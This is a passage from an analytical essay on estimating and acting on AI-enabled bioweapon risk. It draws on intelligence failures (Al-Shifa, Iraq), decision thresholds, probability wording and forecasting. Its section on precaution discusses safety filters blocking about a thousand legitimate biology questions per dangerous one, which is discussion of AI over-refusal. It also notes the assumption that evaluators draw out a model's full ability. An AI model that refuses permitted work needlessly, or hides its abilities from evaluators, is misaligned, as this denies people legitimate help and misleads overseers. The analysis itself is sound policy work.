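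He starts from a hypothetical result. Suppose a randomized trial found that AI help enabled another 10 percent of people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics to synthesize a virus as complex as influenza. Suppose also that an expert panel rated attack plans made with AI help as satisfactory. Righetti then works through six questions. These are his central values for people with such a degree:

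| Question | Without the AI help | With it |
|---|---|---|
| How many people have this training? | 20 million | 20 million |
| What share could make the virus in a laboratory? | 1% | 11% |
| What share would still be caught or stopped? | 33% | 33% |
| How many would try in a year, per million? | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| How likely is an attack to become an epidemic? | 20% | 20% |
| How many people might an epidemic kill? | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

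Righetti does the same for about 150,000 laboratory biologists with doctorates and 200 million other people. Adding the groups together, he estimates that the AI help would raise the yearly chance of such an epidemic from 0.15 percent to 1.0 percent, and expected deaths from 2,000 a year to 14,000. (The totals come from simulations over ranges of values, so multiplying the figures in the table does not give exactly the same results.) His 90 percent ranges for the yearly chance are wide, at 0.02 to 1.4 percent without the help and 0.15 to 13 percent with it. Six subject experts and five "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records, reviewed the work. Their median estimates rose from 0.1 to 0.6 percent.

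The method's main benefit is showing where people disagree. Among people with a bachelor's degree, the share who could make the virus rises from 1 to 11 percent and the rate of attempts doubles, so their contribution to the risk rises 22-fold. The contribution from biologists with doctorates only doubles. Most of the increase therefore depends on the jump from 1 to 11 percent, which Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubts AI instructions can produce. If the share who could make the virus stayed the same in every group, nearly all the added risk would disappear. The table does not include quiz scores, so a developer who has only those scores still has to estimate what people could do with the model's help.

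The estimated rate of attempts rests on very few historical cases, and a tenfold error in it would change the answer tenfold. Ability and willingness may also be linked. Hymans thinks the groups that most want such weapons are the least able to do professional science. If so, these estimates are probably too high. But a determined person may work harder to learn, as Breivik did, in which case the estimates could be too low.

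Ben Ouagrham-Gormley has used an informal version of the same exercise. She asked a former Soviet weapons scientist whether terrorists could make an anthrax weapon, and he said it would be easy. She then had him describe each stage, and at every one he thought of another skill they would need. He finally conceded that it was not so simple. American veterans changed their minds in the same way. The exercise helps experts recall steps they had forgotten, but an attacker might find a route with fewer steps.

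### What would move the dispute

A laboratory trial with harmless organisms would help most, especially if people with basic training had to complete several linked stages, with some participants using a model and others only the internet. In one trial described in *Bio hazards*, four participants with AI help completed the core tasks, compared with five in the internet-only group. A gain of 10 percentage points in a large trial would support Brent and McKelvey and provide the number needed for Righetti's method. If there were no gain even with a strong model and well-trained users, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's position would look much stronger. The organizers should also record why people failed, because better models may correct bad advice but are less likely to fix poor manual technique.

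Civilian industry could repeat the Stepnogorsk experience without making a weapon. A drug company moving a process to a new plant could compare how long the staff take to get it running with documents alone, with documents and an AI model, and with a visiting expert. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley asks for roughly this kind of evidence, gathered by watching scientists use AI in real experiments.

Automation could make a beginner's lack of skill matter less by doing the manual work, even if the critics are right about the limits of written instructions. Sundaram, a researcher at Cambridge, raises this possibility but quotes a 2025 National Academies report that AI-enabled biological tools "do not necessarily reduce the bottlenecks" between digital design and physical work. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that new equipment creates new problems, which an unskilled user may not recognize.

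If police caught a small group that had got much further than Aum with a model's help, that would be strong evidence against the critics. Another decade without such a case would support the critics only weakly, because so few groups try. Vogel, writing for the Finnish think tank Centrum Balticum, says that AI can be a concern for bioweapons development but that the possibility "remains distant". Ben Ouagrham-Gormley does not treat the barriers as permanent either. When Alexander Montgomery, another reviewer in the roundtable, suggested letting hostile groups waste their money on weapons they could not make, she rejected the idea, partly because "what is unachievable in one context may be achievable in another".

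## Weighing false alarms against missed threats

Developers and governments have to decide how to handle an AI model before anyone knows how much it would help a novice make a weapon. Officials who suspect that a foreign factory is making weapons are in the same position. They cannot decide from the probability of a threat alone, because the right decision also depends on the downsides of each response and how much harm it would prevent.

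### The decision rule

Suppose a government suspects that a factory makes biological weapons. Let *p* be the probability that it does, *D* the damage the weapons would cause if nobody intervened, *L* the part of that damage a particular response would prevent, and *C* the cost of the response. If the government does nothing, its expected loss is *pD*. If it acts, it loses *C* for certain and expects to lose another *p*(*D* − *L*). Acting is better when *C* + *p*(*D* − *L*) is less than *pD*, which simplifies to *pL* > *C*. The government should therefore act when the probability of the threat, times the loss that acting would prevent, exceeds the cost of acting. The break-even probability is *C*/*L*.

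Now suppose the government puts the probability at 10 percent and is considering two responses. (All the figures are invented, and the units could be lives, money or some mixture.)

| Response | Cost | Loss prevented if the factory makes weapons | Expected loss prevented at 10% | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search shipments to the factory for six months | 5 | 300 | 30 | 1.7% |
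| Bomb the factory | 200 | 900 | 90 | 22% |

The government should search the shipments but not bomb the factory, even though bombing would prevent three times as much damage. It can stop the searches if they turn up only vaccine flasks, but it cannot undo an air strike.

At 30 percent, bombing is better than doing nothing, with a net benefit of 270 − 200 = 70, but searching is better still, with a net benefit of 90 − 5 = 85. Bombing becomes the best option only above about 32 percent. An official who compares a drastic response only with doing nothing will therefore choose the drastic response too readily.

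Waiting for more evidence can also be better than acting at once. Suppose the probability is 50 percent and a conclusive report will arrive in six months. Bombing now has a net benefit of 450 − 200 = 250. If the government waits and bombs only if the report confirms the weapons, the net benefit is 0.5 × (900 − 200) = 350, minus whatever it loses if an attack comes first. On these figures, waiting is better unless a real weapons plant has more than about a 29 percent chance of causing the damage within those six months. An official therefore needs to know how soon a threat could arise as well as how probable it is.

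### Moving the threshold or improving the evidence

An agency that misses too many weapons plants can raise the alarm on weaker evidence, or it can get better evidence. Suppose it watches 1,000 suspicious sites, of which 100 make weapons. (These figures are also invented. The last two columns count each false alarm as one unit of cost.)

| | Weapons sites missed | False alarms | Total cost if a miss is ten times as bad | Total cost if both errors are equally bad |
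|---|---|---|---|---|
| High threshold | 50 | 45 | 545 | 95 |
| Low threshold, same evidence | 20 | 180 | 380 | 200 |
| Better evidence | 20 | 36 | 236 | 56 |

The agency finds 30 more weapons sites by lowering its threshold, but it also raises 135 more false alarms. The change is worthwhile if a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, but not if the two are equally bad. Better evidence reduces both kinds of error, so it helps regardless of which is worse.

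After 1991, American analysts in effect required less evidence to judge Iraq a threat. Better evidence usually takes time and money, but some of the checks that agencies neglected were cheap, such as asking for the Medusa rocket's specifications or sending unlabeled control samples to the Minnesota laboratory.

### Probability neglect and the case for early warning

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the factory makes weapons but reports 30 percent, because missing a weapons plant would be much worse than a false alarm. An official who multiplies the 30 percent by the loss from a missed plant then counts that loss twice, and bombing appears better than doing nothing. No inflated figure could suit every reader, because the search and the air strike have different break-even probabilities, and two governments may have different amounts at stake, as the United States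 and Israel did over the Syrian reactor.

For these reasons, the difference in harm between the two errors should affect the decision but not the estimate of probability. Friedman and Zeckhauser reach a similar conclusion. They use "probability neglect" to mean focusing on how bad an outcome would be and giving too little attention to how likely it is, and "consequence neglect" to mean the reverse. Analysts can avoid both by stating likelihood and consequences separately and then considering them together.

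Critics fault the 2002 Iraq estimate for judging that Iraq "has continued" its weapons programs without giving a probability. Officials already knew how bad an Iraqi nuclear weapon would be and needed to know how likely one was. Without a probability, readers could go on thinking about the worst outcome. Vague wording does the most harm when the probability is small. A "remote" chance might be one in a hundred or one in a million. For an attack that would kill a million people, expected deaths would be 10,000 in the first case and one in the second.

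Paulos (2006), in *Who's Counting*, quotes an extreme example of probability neglect from the journalist Ron Suskind. By Suskind's account, Vice President Dick Cheney held that if there was even a 1 percent chance of "the unimaginable", the government should "act as if it is a certainty". According to the London Review of Books, the doctrine arose after Cheney learned in late 2001 that Osama bin Laden had met a former head of Pakistan's atomic energy commission. A 1 percent chance of a terrorist nuclear bomb justifies a great deal of effort, but treating it as a certainty multiplies the expected loss by a hundred, and so would justify responses up to a hundred times larger than the risk warrants. The doctrine also contradicts itself whenever a response has a 1 percent chance of causing another disaster. In the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes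 the same objection to the precautionary principle, which he says forbids every course of action, including doing nothing.

The opposing view is that analysts must warn early and forcefully, because by the time the evidence is good it may be too late to act. Paul Pillar, a former national intelligence officer, said in 2006 in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Intelligence, Policy, and the War in Iraq* that Americans "do not do expensive, risky things just based on warning". If he is right, officials may treat a reported 10 percent chance of catastrophe as zero, and analysts may be tempted to make it sound larger.

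Early reports are also easy to dismiss. In 1941 the American ambassador in Tokyo passed on a report that Japan planned to attack Hawaii. The Navy traced it to the Peruvian ambassador's chef and discarded it. Friedman and Zeckhauser agree that the chef's report alone didn't justify a warning, but they doubt that the Navy should have forgotten it, since several independent reports like it would have deserved serious attention.

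Consequences should influence what analysts look for, which reports they keep and how soon they tell someone, as those who want early warning argue. But analysts can do all this without changing the probability. They can warn early of a catastrophe with a 5 percent chance and still report the chance as 5 percent. Officials have time for only a few warnings, so someone has to choose which possibilities are significant. Friedman and Zeckhauser therefore go too far when they suggest that analysts need not make this judgment if they list the possibilities with their likelihoods and consequences. Exaggeration is a poor way to win officials' attention, because once officials learn that analysts inflate their figures, they will discount the accurate ones too.

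### The strike on Al-Shifa

On August 7, 1998, al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, killing 224 people. Thirteen days later the United States fired cruise missiles at training camps in Afghanistan and at Al-Shifa, a pharmaceutical plant in Khartoum, Sudan. According to the encyclopedia article *Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory*, the plant was the largest of its kind in the city, and the missiles killed one employee and wounded eleven.

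The case against the plant depended largely on a soil sample. The CIA reported that soil from near the plant contained EMPTA, a chemical used to make the nerve agent VX, and that EMPTA had no commercial use. Officials also believed that the plant belonged to Sudan's Military Industrial Corporation, to which bin Laden had given money. But *Response to the President Concerning the Al-Shifa Target* (Clarke and McCarthy, 2000), a White House memorandum defending the strike, acknowledged that officials had inferred this connection partly from the soil sample. The same sample therefore supported both the claim about chemical weapons and the claim about bin Laden. Senior State Department officials thought they had independent confirmation, but the 9/11 Commission concluded that they were probably relying on the same report.

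Mary McCarthy, one of the memorandum's two writers, had been more doubtful before the strike. She had told Samuel Berger, the national security adviser, that the government would need "much better intelligence on this facility" before seriously considering any options. Berger later recalled wondering what would happen if the government spared the plant and terrorists released nerve gas in the New York subway two weeks later. He was right to consider that loss, but he also needed to ask how likely it was, how much of it the strike would prevent and what harm the strike would do.

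Daniel Benjamin and Steven Simon, who were on the National Security Council staff at the time, wrote in The New York Review of Books in 2001 that the CIA knew the plant made medicines but that Berger and the cabinet never got that information. Without it, the officials could not have weighed the loss of the medicines against the danger of nerve gas. President Clinton did weigh harm against benefit for another Sudanese target, a tannery believed to belong to bin Laden. He removed it from the list because destroying it would have killed uninvolved people without significantly harming al-Qaeda.

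It is also unclear how much the strike could have prevented. Benjamin and Simon cite a former al-Qaeda member who testified that people had told him of chemical weapons work at a different site in Khartoum in 1993 or 1994. This testimony makes a chemical weapons program more plausible, but if both sites were involved, as Benjamin and Simon think is probable, bombing Al-Shifa was less useful because it left the other site standing.

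The plant's owner commissioned tests of samples from the ruins. Rouhi (1999), in *Analytical credibility*, reports that the laboratories found neither EMPTA nor EMPA, the substance it breaks down into. The absence of EMPTA means little, because chemists experimenting with Sudanese soil could recover less than 2 percent of it after five days. EMPA can probably last for years, so its absence is more informative. Benjamin dismissed the owner's investigation, noting in The New York Review of Books that the owner was suing the United States and that rain and firefighters' water had repeatedly washed the site. These are reasons to give the results less weight, but not to ignore them. The soil experiments also cast some doubt on the American sample, which a laboratory reportedly analyzed a month after its collection. Little EMPTA should have remained by then unless the soil had contained a great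 deal of it or someone had preserved the sample well.

Al-Shifa was probably a false alarm, though nobody has proved it. Clinton and his senior advisers continued to defend their judgment, but the 9/11 Commission wrote in 2004 that no independent evidence had emerged to support it. According to Human Rights Watch, the United States refused to let an independent laboratory analyze the soil sample. Benjamin and Simon explain that publicity about the sample could have endangered the person who collected it. That was a good reason for secrecy, but a second government laboratory could have secretly repeated the test before the strike if enough soil was left.

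Eric Reeves, a critic of both the strike and the Sudanese government, argued in the same exchange that the United States should have acted only on compelling evidence it could show the world. Benjamin replied that the president could not wait for courtroom evidence he might never get. Neither standard of proof is right for every response. The evidence Clinton had could justify watching the plant or collecting more soil, but it is much harder to see how it justified destroying a medicine factory.

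This false alarm may also have raised the chance of missing a later opportunity to act against a real threat. The 9/11 Commission thought that the weak Al-Shifa evidence, the missiles' failure to kill bin Laden and the partisan reaction probably had a cumulative effect on later decisions about using force against him. Berger denied feeling constrained.

### The cost of the Iraq war

The Iraq war was a far more harmful response to a false alarm. Between 2003 and 2011, almost 4,500 American troops and more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians died. The October 2002 estimate cannot be blamed for all of these deaths. According to The Nation's *Cherry-picked Intelligence*, Pillar wrote in 2006 that intelligence on Iraqi weapons had not driven the decision to go to war. If he was right, a better estimate might have weakened the public case for the war without preventing it.

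Even a correct estimate that Iraq had chemical weapons would not have justified the invasion by itself. American agencies had believed for years that Iraq had up to 100 tons of chemical agent, and the United States had not invaded. The decision should have depended on how much more harm a war would prevent than sanctions and inspections would, and whether that difference was worth the deaths. Pillar accepted that there was a legitimate case that containment was breaking down, because other countries were tiring of sanctions and the American troops in Saudi Arabia were a liability, but he thought the case against war was stronger.

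The October 2002 estimate also gave a reason to wait, because most agencies judged that Iraq would not have a nuclear weapon before 2007 to 2009. A few more months of inspections would therefore have added little nuclear risk and might have lowered the estimated probability that Iraq was rebuilding its program. The fear that Iraq might use biological or chemical weapons, or give them to terrorists, was a better argument for haste. But the government still needed to estimate how likely either was within those months, since an invasion might also have led Iraq to use any such weapons it had.

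### Realized losses and risks run

When an agency misses a threat, the realized loss is the damage that follows. The risk run is the damage that could have followed, multiplied by its probability. The Soviet Union never went to war with Biopreparat's weapons, so the realized loss from underrating that program was small. But suppose there was a 1 percent chance of a war in which those weapons would have killed a million people. The risk run was then 10,000 expected deaths. If Western governments could have prevented a tenth of those by stockpiling vaccines and antibiotics, the cost of the intelligence failure was 1,000 expected deaths, although nobody died. (These figures are invented.)

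The agencies also underrated al-Qaeda's biological work, though this is a milder example. According to the WMD Commission's *Al-Qa'ida in Afghanistan*, they had still correctly judged that the group had limited ability to cause mass casualties with unconventional weapons. Governments ran a risk they did not fully understand, but it did not lead to the losses they feared.

The attacks of September 11, 2001, by contrast, killed almost 3,000 people. The 9/11 Commission describes officials who underestimated the size of the threat. After the embassy bombings, according to one member of the National Security Council staff, they thought al-Qaeda could kill hundreds of people, not thousands. Pillar rejects the claim that the government failed to understand the threat, and says that the country rarely pays for costly protection until after a disaster. These accounts are compatible, because officials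 who thought an attack was likely but underestimated its size by a factor of ten would have had too low a figure for *L*, and expensive protection would not have seemed worth the money.

A government that searches shipments whenever it sees a 10 percent chance of a weapons plant will be wrong nine times out of ten, but in the first example that is still the right policy. Critics will think the government overreacts if they count only the fruitless searches, or does too little if they remember only the one attack it failed to stop.

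### The costs of precaution with AI models

The rule applies to an AI model that might help someone make a biological weapon. A developer can respond in several ways, and each has a drawback if the model turns out to be harmless.

| Measure | Main cost if the model is harmless | How easily the developer can reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards that block some answers | Scientists lose help with legitimate work | Easily, by loosening them |
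| Access only for approved organizations | Small laboratories and independent researchers wait or go without | Easily, by approving more users |
| Delayed release | Everyone goes without the model for that time | The developer can release the model but cannot recover the lost months |
| Halted training | Everyone goes without the model, and the developer's work stops | The developer can restart, but rivals may have moved ahead |

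*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) advises developers and governments to set risk thresholds with a margin of safety and to err on the side of safety when data are limited. This is sound advice for cheap measures. But a margin of safety lowers the alarm threshold and produces more false alarms, so it should be smaller when the measure is more expensive. For example, a test result may justify adding a filter but not halting training.

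Raman and colleagues also warn that probability estimates for rare catastrophes may span a very broad range. Even so, if the lowest plausible probability is above the break-even point for a safeguard, a developer should add the safeguard without waiting for a more exact figure.

Righetti's scenario, in which AI help adds about 12,000 expected deaths a year from engineered viruses, lets us compare the harm from false alarms and missed threats in lives lost. Suppose, using invented figures, that an evaluator sees a 10 percent chance that a model gives this much help and thinks safeguards would prevent half of the harm. The safeguards would then prevent 600 expected deaths a year. They would be a mistake if, by blocking legitimate research, they delayed medical advances that would have saved more than 600 lives a year. Halting the model's training could prevent at most 1,200 expected deaths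 a year, but it would also sacrifice everything the model might have contributed to medicine and other work. It would prevent far fewer deaths if another company soon released a similar model.

Safeguards can block a lot of legitimate work because so few users mean harm. Suppose ten of every million biology questions come from would-be attackers, and a filter blocks 95 percent of those and 1 percent of the rest. For every million questions, it would block nine or ten from attackers and about 10,000 from other users, or roughly a thousand legitimate questions for each dangerous one. Blocking that many may be worthwhile if an answer would remove a serious obstacle for an attacker, but not if the same answer is in a textbook. Some of the blocked users may be working on vaccines or on detecting outbreaks, in which case the filter also weakens the defense against biological weapons.

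Anthropic reduced false alarms when it cut the number of biology questions blocked on Claude Fable 5. A filter that was better at telling dangerous questions from innocent ones could have done this without letting more dangerous ones through. If Anthropic only raised the threshold for blocking, it accepted more missed threats in exchange.

Releasing a model is irreversible if the developer publishes it for anyone to download, because the developer cannot get the copies back. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can withdraw it later. Delaying publication therefore keeps other choices open, and the delay is more useful if the developer uses the time to run better tests.

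Precaution can also damage a developer's credibility. If a company announces that one model after another might help terrorists and no attack follows, officials and users may stop listening. They cannot easily tell whether the models were harmless or the safeguards worked, because there would be no attack in either case. A publicly announced halt to training risks much more credibility than a filter that few people notice. The company can limit the damage by saying from the start how likely it thinks the danger is. If it has put the chance at one in ten, several years without an attack would not show that it exaggerated.

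## How to state a judgment that rests on thin evidence

The 2002 estimate expressed high confidence in claims about Iraq that rested on very little evidence. In 2025 AI developers wrote that they could not rule out a danger. Readers could not tell from either wording how probable the danger was. American intelligence officers have been trying to solve this problem since the early 1950s, and some of their remedies would suit AI evaluations.

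### Sherman Kent's odds

In March 1951 the agencies wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies "should be considered a serious possibility" that year. A few days later, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that oversaw such estimates, what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. The official was startled, because he and his colleagues had taken it to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the wording, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

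In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Kent described his attempt to fix this. He and a colleague first chose 11 phrases and attached odds to each, but found they were drawing finer distinctions than their evidence could support. They started again from the numbers and settled on five ranges. "Probable", for example, meant 75 percent, give or take about 12, and "almost certain" meant 93 percent, give or take about 6.

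Kent reserved "possible" for important events whose odds analysts could not estimate at all, and he did not want anyone to add adjectives such as "serious" to it. AI developers use "could not rule out" in much the same way. Kent also saw a danger that readers who met too many unimportant "possibles" would stop preparing for any of them.

Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the "poets", thought he was giving language a bogus precision. They also argued that many readers would miss the intended odds however carefully analysts chose their words. Kent conceded the second point and gave up printing his table in every estimate.

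An analyst can largely meet the second objection by writing the number next to the word. The National Research Council recommended numerical probabilities in 2011, noting that "unlikely" can mean different things for rain and for a complication in surgery. The National Intelligence Council had declined to use numbers because they would "imply more rigor than we intend", but an analyst who is unsure can give a range, such as 60 to 70 percent. Using only a word is no more cautious, because the word also stands for a range but doesn't show how wide it is.

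### Directive 203

After the failure over Iraq, Congress required the agencies to check whether their reports expressed uncertainty properly. The resulting rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, which dates from 2007. The version now in force, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and gives each phrase a range:

| Phrase | Probability |
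|---|---|
| Almost no chance, or remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, or highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, or improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely, or probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, or highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, or nearly certain | 95–99% |

Analysts who state a level of confidence must put it in a different sentence from the likelihood. They should describe how good their sources are, including any chance of deception, and separate what the sources reported from their own assumptions. If an argument depends on an assumption, they should say so and explain what follows if the assumption is wrong. They should also assess plausible alternatives, name developments that would change their minds, and explain any change from earlier judgments. Under the directive, they should not avoid difficult judgments just to reduce the risk of being wrong.

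The ranges are too wide for some decisions. In the earlier example of a suspected weapons factory, the case for bombing changed at 22 percent and again at about 32 percent, and the range for "unlikely" extends below the first threshold and above the second. The scale also stops at 1 percent, so it has no phrase for a one-in-a-thousand chance of a catastrophe, though a chance that small may still justify a modest precaution. In such cases analysts need to give a number.

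The rules on confidence have worked poorly. According to a National Intelligence University paper written around 2019 and released in 2024, the 2007 directive did not define confidence, and agencies applied different criteria. Senior readers complained that they could not follow sentences that combined likelihood with confidence. The 2015 version separated the two, but the confusion continued, and analysts seemed to choose "moderate" confidence by default.

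This is difficult partly because likelihood and confidence are not fully independent. The university gives an example it calls nonsensical, in which analysts write that one country will "almost certainly" invade another tomorrow but that they have low confidence in this judgment. An analyst needs strong grounds to put the likelihood at 95 percent, and someone with strong grounds should not have low confidence. When the evidence is thin, the analyst should therefore report low confidence and also keep the likelihood close to what they would have estimated before seeing that evidence.

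### Two techniques for checking the reasoning

The agencies also promoted structured analytic techniques, which are set procedures for making an analyst's reasoning visible. Richards Heuer, a former intelligence officer, devised one of the best known, the analysis of competing hypotheses. It has eight steps:

1. List every hypothesis that might explain the situation. Heuer's outline, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, suggests using a group with different perspectives, because people are poor at thinking of all the possibilities.
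2. List the significant evidence.
3. Draw a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, and rate how well they fit, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent).
4. Remove evidence that does not help distinguish between the hypotheses.
5. Add up only the negative ratings for each hypothesis. The one with the least evidence against it ranks as the most likely.
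6. Check whether the result would change if a few crucial items meant something else.
7. Report the conclusions.
8. Name future developments to watch for.

The fourth step is useful. An analyst who followed it would have discarded the strength of Iraq's aluminum tubes as evidence.

*Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) shows with an example that the fifth step is a mistake. Across five items of evidence, hypothesis A has ratings of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2, and hypothesis B has 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. The technique ranks B first because it ignores the four items that strongly favor A. Suppose ratings of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 mean that an item had a 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent chance, respectively, of appearing if the hypothesis were true. If the items are independent, the probability of seeing all five is about 0.066 under A (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1)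 and 0.026 under B (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). An analyst who started at even odds should therefore think A two and a half times as likely as B. The National Research Council adds that the technique ignores how plausible each hypothesis was beforehand.

A key assumptions check is simpler. Artner, Girven and Bruce's RAND study, *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, describes how CIA analysts carried one out. The analysts took a widely shared judgment and identified four assumptions behind it. For each, they set out the evidence for and against, noted missing information, and considered what would follow if the assumption were wrong. They also asked whether the assumption had once been true but no longer was. Finally, they stated their confidence in each assumption, recorded dissents, and judged how much the conclusion depended on that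 assumption.

### Whether the techniques work

Mandel and colleagues tested the analysis of competing hypotheses on 50 British intelligence analysts. They had half the analysts learn and use the method and let the rest work however they liked. The analysts had to judge which of four fictional tribes a detainee belonged to, given the size of each tribe and 12 facts about the detainee. The researchers calculated that the correct probabilities were 8, 15, 46 and 31 percent.

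Analysts who used the technique were off by 26 percentage points on average, and the others by 21, a difference that could be due to chance. The technique helped analysts recognize which facts were informative, but this did not make their final answers more accurate.

The detainee could belong to only one tribe, so each analyst's four probabilities should have added up to 100 percent, but the totals averaged 177 percent in the group that used the technique and 154 percent in the other. Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's answers to total 100 percent, which reduced the average error from 23 points to 15. They then averaged the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts, and the error fell to 9 points, 61 percent below the original.

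This improvement is less impressive than it looks, because someone who knew nothing and answered 25 percent for every tribe would have been off by only 13.5 points, a smaller error than the typical analyst's even after the adjustment. Much of the gain came from pulling extreme answers toward the middle, and averaging reduced the error of randomly generated answers by a similar amount. But averaging also ranked the tribes more accurately, which it did not do for the random answers, so the analysts had some knowledge to combine.

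The experiment tested only part of the technique, because the researchers supplied all the hypotheses and told the analysts to treat the evidence as truthful. Weapons analysts might want the technique mainly to help them think of an explanation they had missed, such as a rocket, and the experiment could not show whether it does that.

Other evidence is mixed. Artner and colleagues interviewed managers and analysts in 2014 and found that no agency routinely measured how the techniques affected its work. In one earlier study, structured hypothesis testing markedly improved accuracy in one experiment but had little effect in another. In other research, appointing a devil's advocate sometimes made people more confident in the view they already favored.

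Artner and colleagues also read a sample of intelligence reports. Only six of 29 long CIA assessments openly used a structured technique. Across the whole sample, the reports that used one generally considered a wider range of outcomes, but the reviewers judged only quality and did not check which reports proved right. The reports that used techniques were all about how events might develop, and none used them to settle a question of present fact, such as whether a country has a hidden weapons program.

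In 2018 Welton Chang and colleagues, including Mandel, made two more general criticisms. The first was that a technique designed to make analysts less overconfident may make them underconfident, and nobody was checking for this. This concern is realistic, since Mandel had already found that analysts' strategic forecasts were underconfident. The second was that breaking a problem into dozens of small ratings may add random error, because each rating is another chance to be inconsistent.

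The case for the key assumptions check is better, though nobody seems to have tested its effect on accuracy either. It doesn't produce a ranking that could mislead anyone, and Artner and colleagues found that the few reports that used it distinguished assumptions from judgments particularly clearly.

### Forecasting tournaments

Testing whether a method improves accuracy requires a scoring rule, and a bad rule can do harm. Friedman and Zeckhauser criticize the common idea that analysts should try to raise their "batting average". Suppose an analyst in 2012 thinks there is a 60 percent chance that Bashar al-Assad will stay in power for the year. If she predicts that he will stay, her expected score is 0.6. If she instead reports 60 and 40 percent, and her score is the probability she gave to the actual outcome, she can expect only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, so the rule rewards her for sounding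 certain.

A penalty equal to the square of the error removes this incentive. Suppose she believes the probability is 60 percent. If she says 60 percent, her expected penalty is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. If she says 100 percent, it is 0.6 × 0² + 0.4 × 1² = 0.4. Her expected penalty is lowest when she reports the probability she believes.

In forecasting tournaments, people assign probabilities to events, and the organizers score them once the outcomes are known. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, analyzed four years of tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. Training in probabilistic reasoning, working in teams designed to resist groupthink, and identifying and tracking the best forecasters all improved accuracy. The evidence for these methods is better than the evidence for any structured technique, because it comes from repeated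 experiments on real events.

Forecasters outside the agencies are not necessarily more accurate than the analysts inside them. Mandel (2019) favors combining analysts' judgments statistically, but he advised skepticism about a claim that a prediction market run within the intelligence community had been more accurate than traditional analysis.

Tournaments also need questions that somebody can answer soon, and hidden weapons programs like Syria's can take decades to come to light. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, a summary of a paper by RAND and the forecasting company Metaculus, describes a partial solution, which is to break a broad scenario into observable signals and ask forecasters about each one. For a suspected reactor, one question might be whether the country will import a certain amount of graphite within a year. The organizers can score those forecasts even if nobody ever enters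 the building, but forecasters who predict graphite imports well won't necessarily be good at judging whether a country is building a bomb.

Another RAND paper, *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, May 2026), proposes that analysts add forecasting methods to the structured techniques they already use. This is easier for agencies to accept than replacing those techniques. But if they keep a method that distorts the evidence, as the fifth step of Heuer's method does, phrasing probabilities better will not correct the distortion.

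### Belief and plausibility

Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks that a single probability is often the wrong way to describe AI risk. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, asks the reader to imagine a six-sided die with only three sides visible. One has a star on it and two are blank. There are three reasonable answers to the question of whether the next roll will be a star:

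- The evidence directly supports a star on one side out of six, or 17 percent. Lohn calls this *belief*.
- The evidence rules out a star on only two sides, which leaves four out of six, or 67 percent. He calls this *plausibility*.
- If the hidden sides resemble the visible ones, one side in three has a star, so the *probability* is 33 percent.

The 50-point gap between belief and plausibility is the share of the die's sides that nobody has seen. The 33 percent probability depends on an assumption about the hidden sides. That assumption may be badly wrong if an opponent chose which sides to show, as a government does when it guides inspectors around a site.

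Suppose the star stands for a weapons plant. In the factory example, searching shipments was worthwhile if the probability of a weapons plant was above 1.7 percent. The belief of 17 percent is higher than that, so the government should search shipments no matter what is on the hidden sides of the die. Bombing was better than doing nothing only if the probability was above 22 percent, which lies between belief and plausibility. The government therefore can't tell from the evidence whether bombing is better than doing nothing, and it should try to see another side of the die.

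The two figures may also explain why experts disagree. In one study, a group worried about AI put the chance that it would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25 percent, while a group of skeptics put it at 0.1 percent. Lohn calculates probability by dividing the evidence for a catastrophe by all the evidence, for and against. Both groups could assign the same weight, 0.0005, to the evidence for a catastrophe. The skeptics would reach 0.1 percent if they gave 0.4995 to the evidence against, and the worried group would reach 25 percent if it gave only 0.0015. They would then disagree about the case against a catastrophe and about how much remains unknown. Lohn does not claim that the groups reasoned this way, since nobody asked them.

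The example also shows a weakness. The worried group would have reached 25 percent while regarding 99.8 percent of the question as unknown, and few officials would want to act on the first number without knowing the second.

There is also no agreed way to combine several experts' judgments. In Lohn's example, two experts are 15 and 20 percent certain of a catastrophe. If the rest of each expert's judgment is ignorance, their combined belief is 32 percent. If the rest is certainty that no catastrophe will occur, their combined belief is 3 or 4 percent, depending on the formula. Lohn acknowledges this problem, and also that people have less practice estimating belief and plausibility than probability.

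His practical advice doesn't depend on the formulas. Officials should still ask how likely a danger is, but they should also ask how strong the evidence for it is and, separately, how strong the evidence against it is. If analysts had been required to answer that second question about Iraq, they could not so easily have treated the lack of evidence as a sign of concealment.

### Declared assumptions in AI evaluations

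Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, propose something close to a key assumptions check for AI. They want regulators to require each developer to publish the assumptions behind its evaluations and justify them to outside experts. When a developer concludes from its tests that a model is safe, it relies on at least three:

- The testers have thought of every important way the model could cause harm.
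- A model that fails the proxy tasks would also fail at the real one.
- The testers have drawn out the model's full ability.

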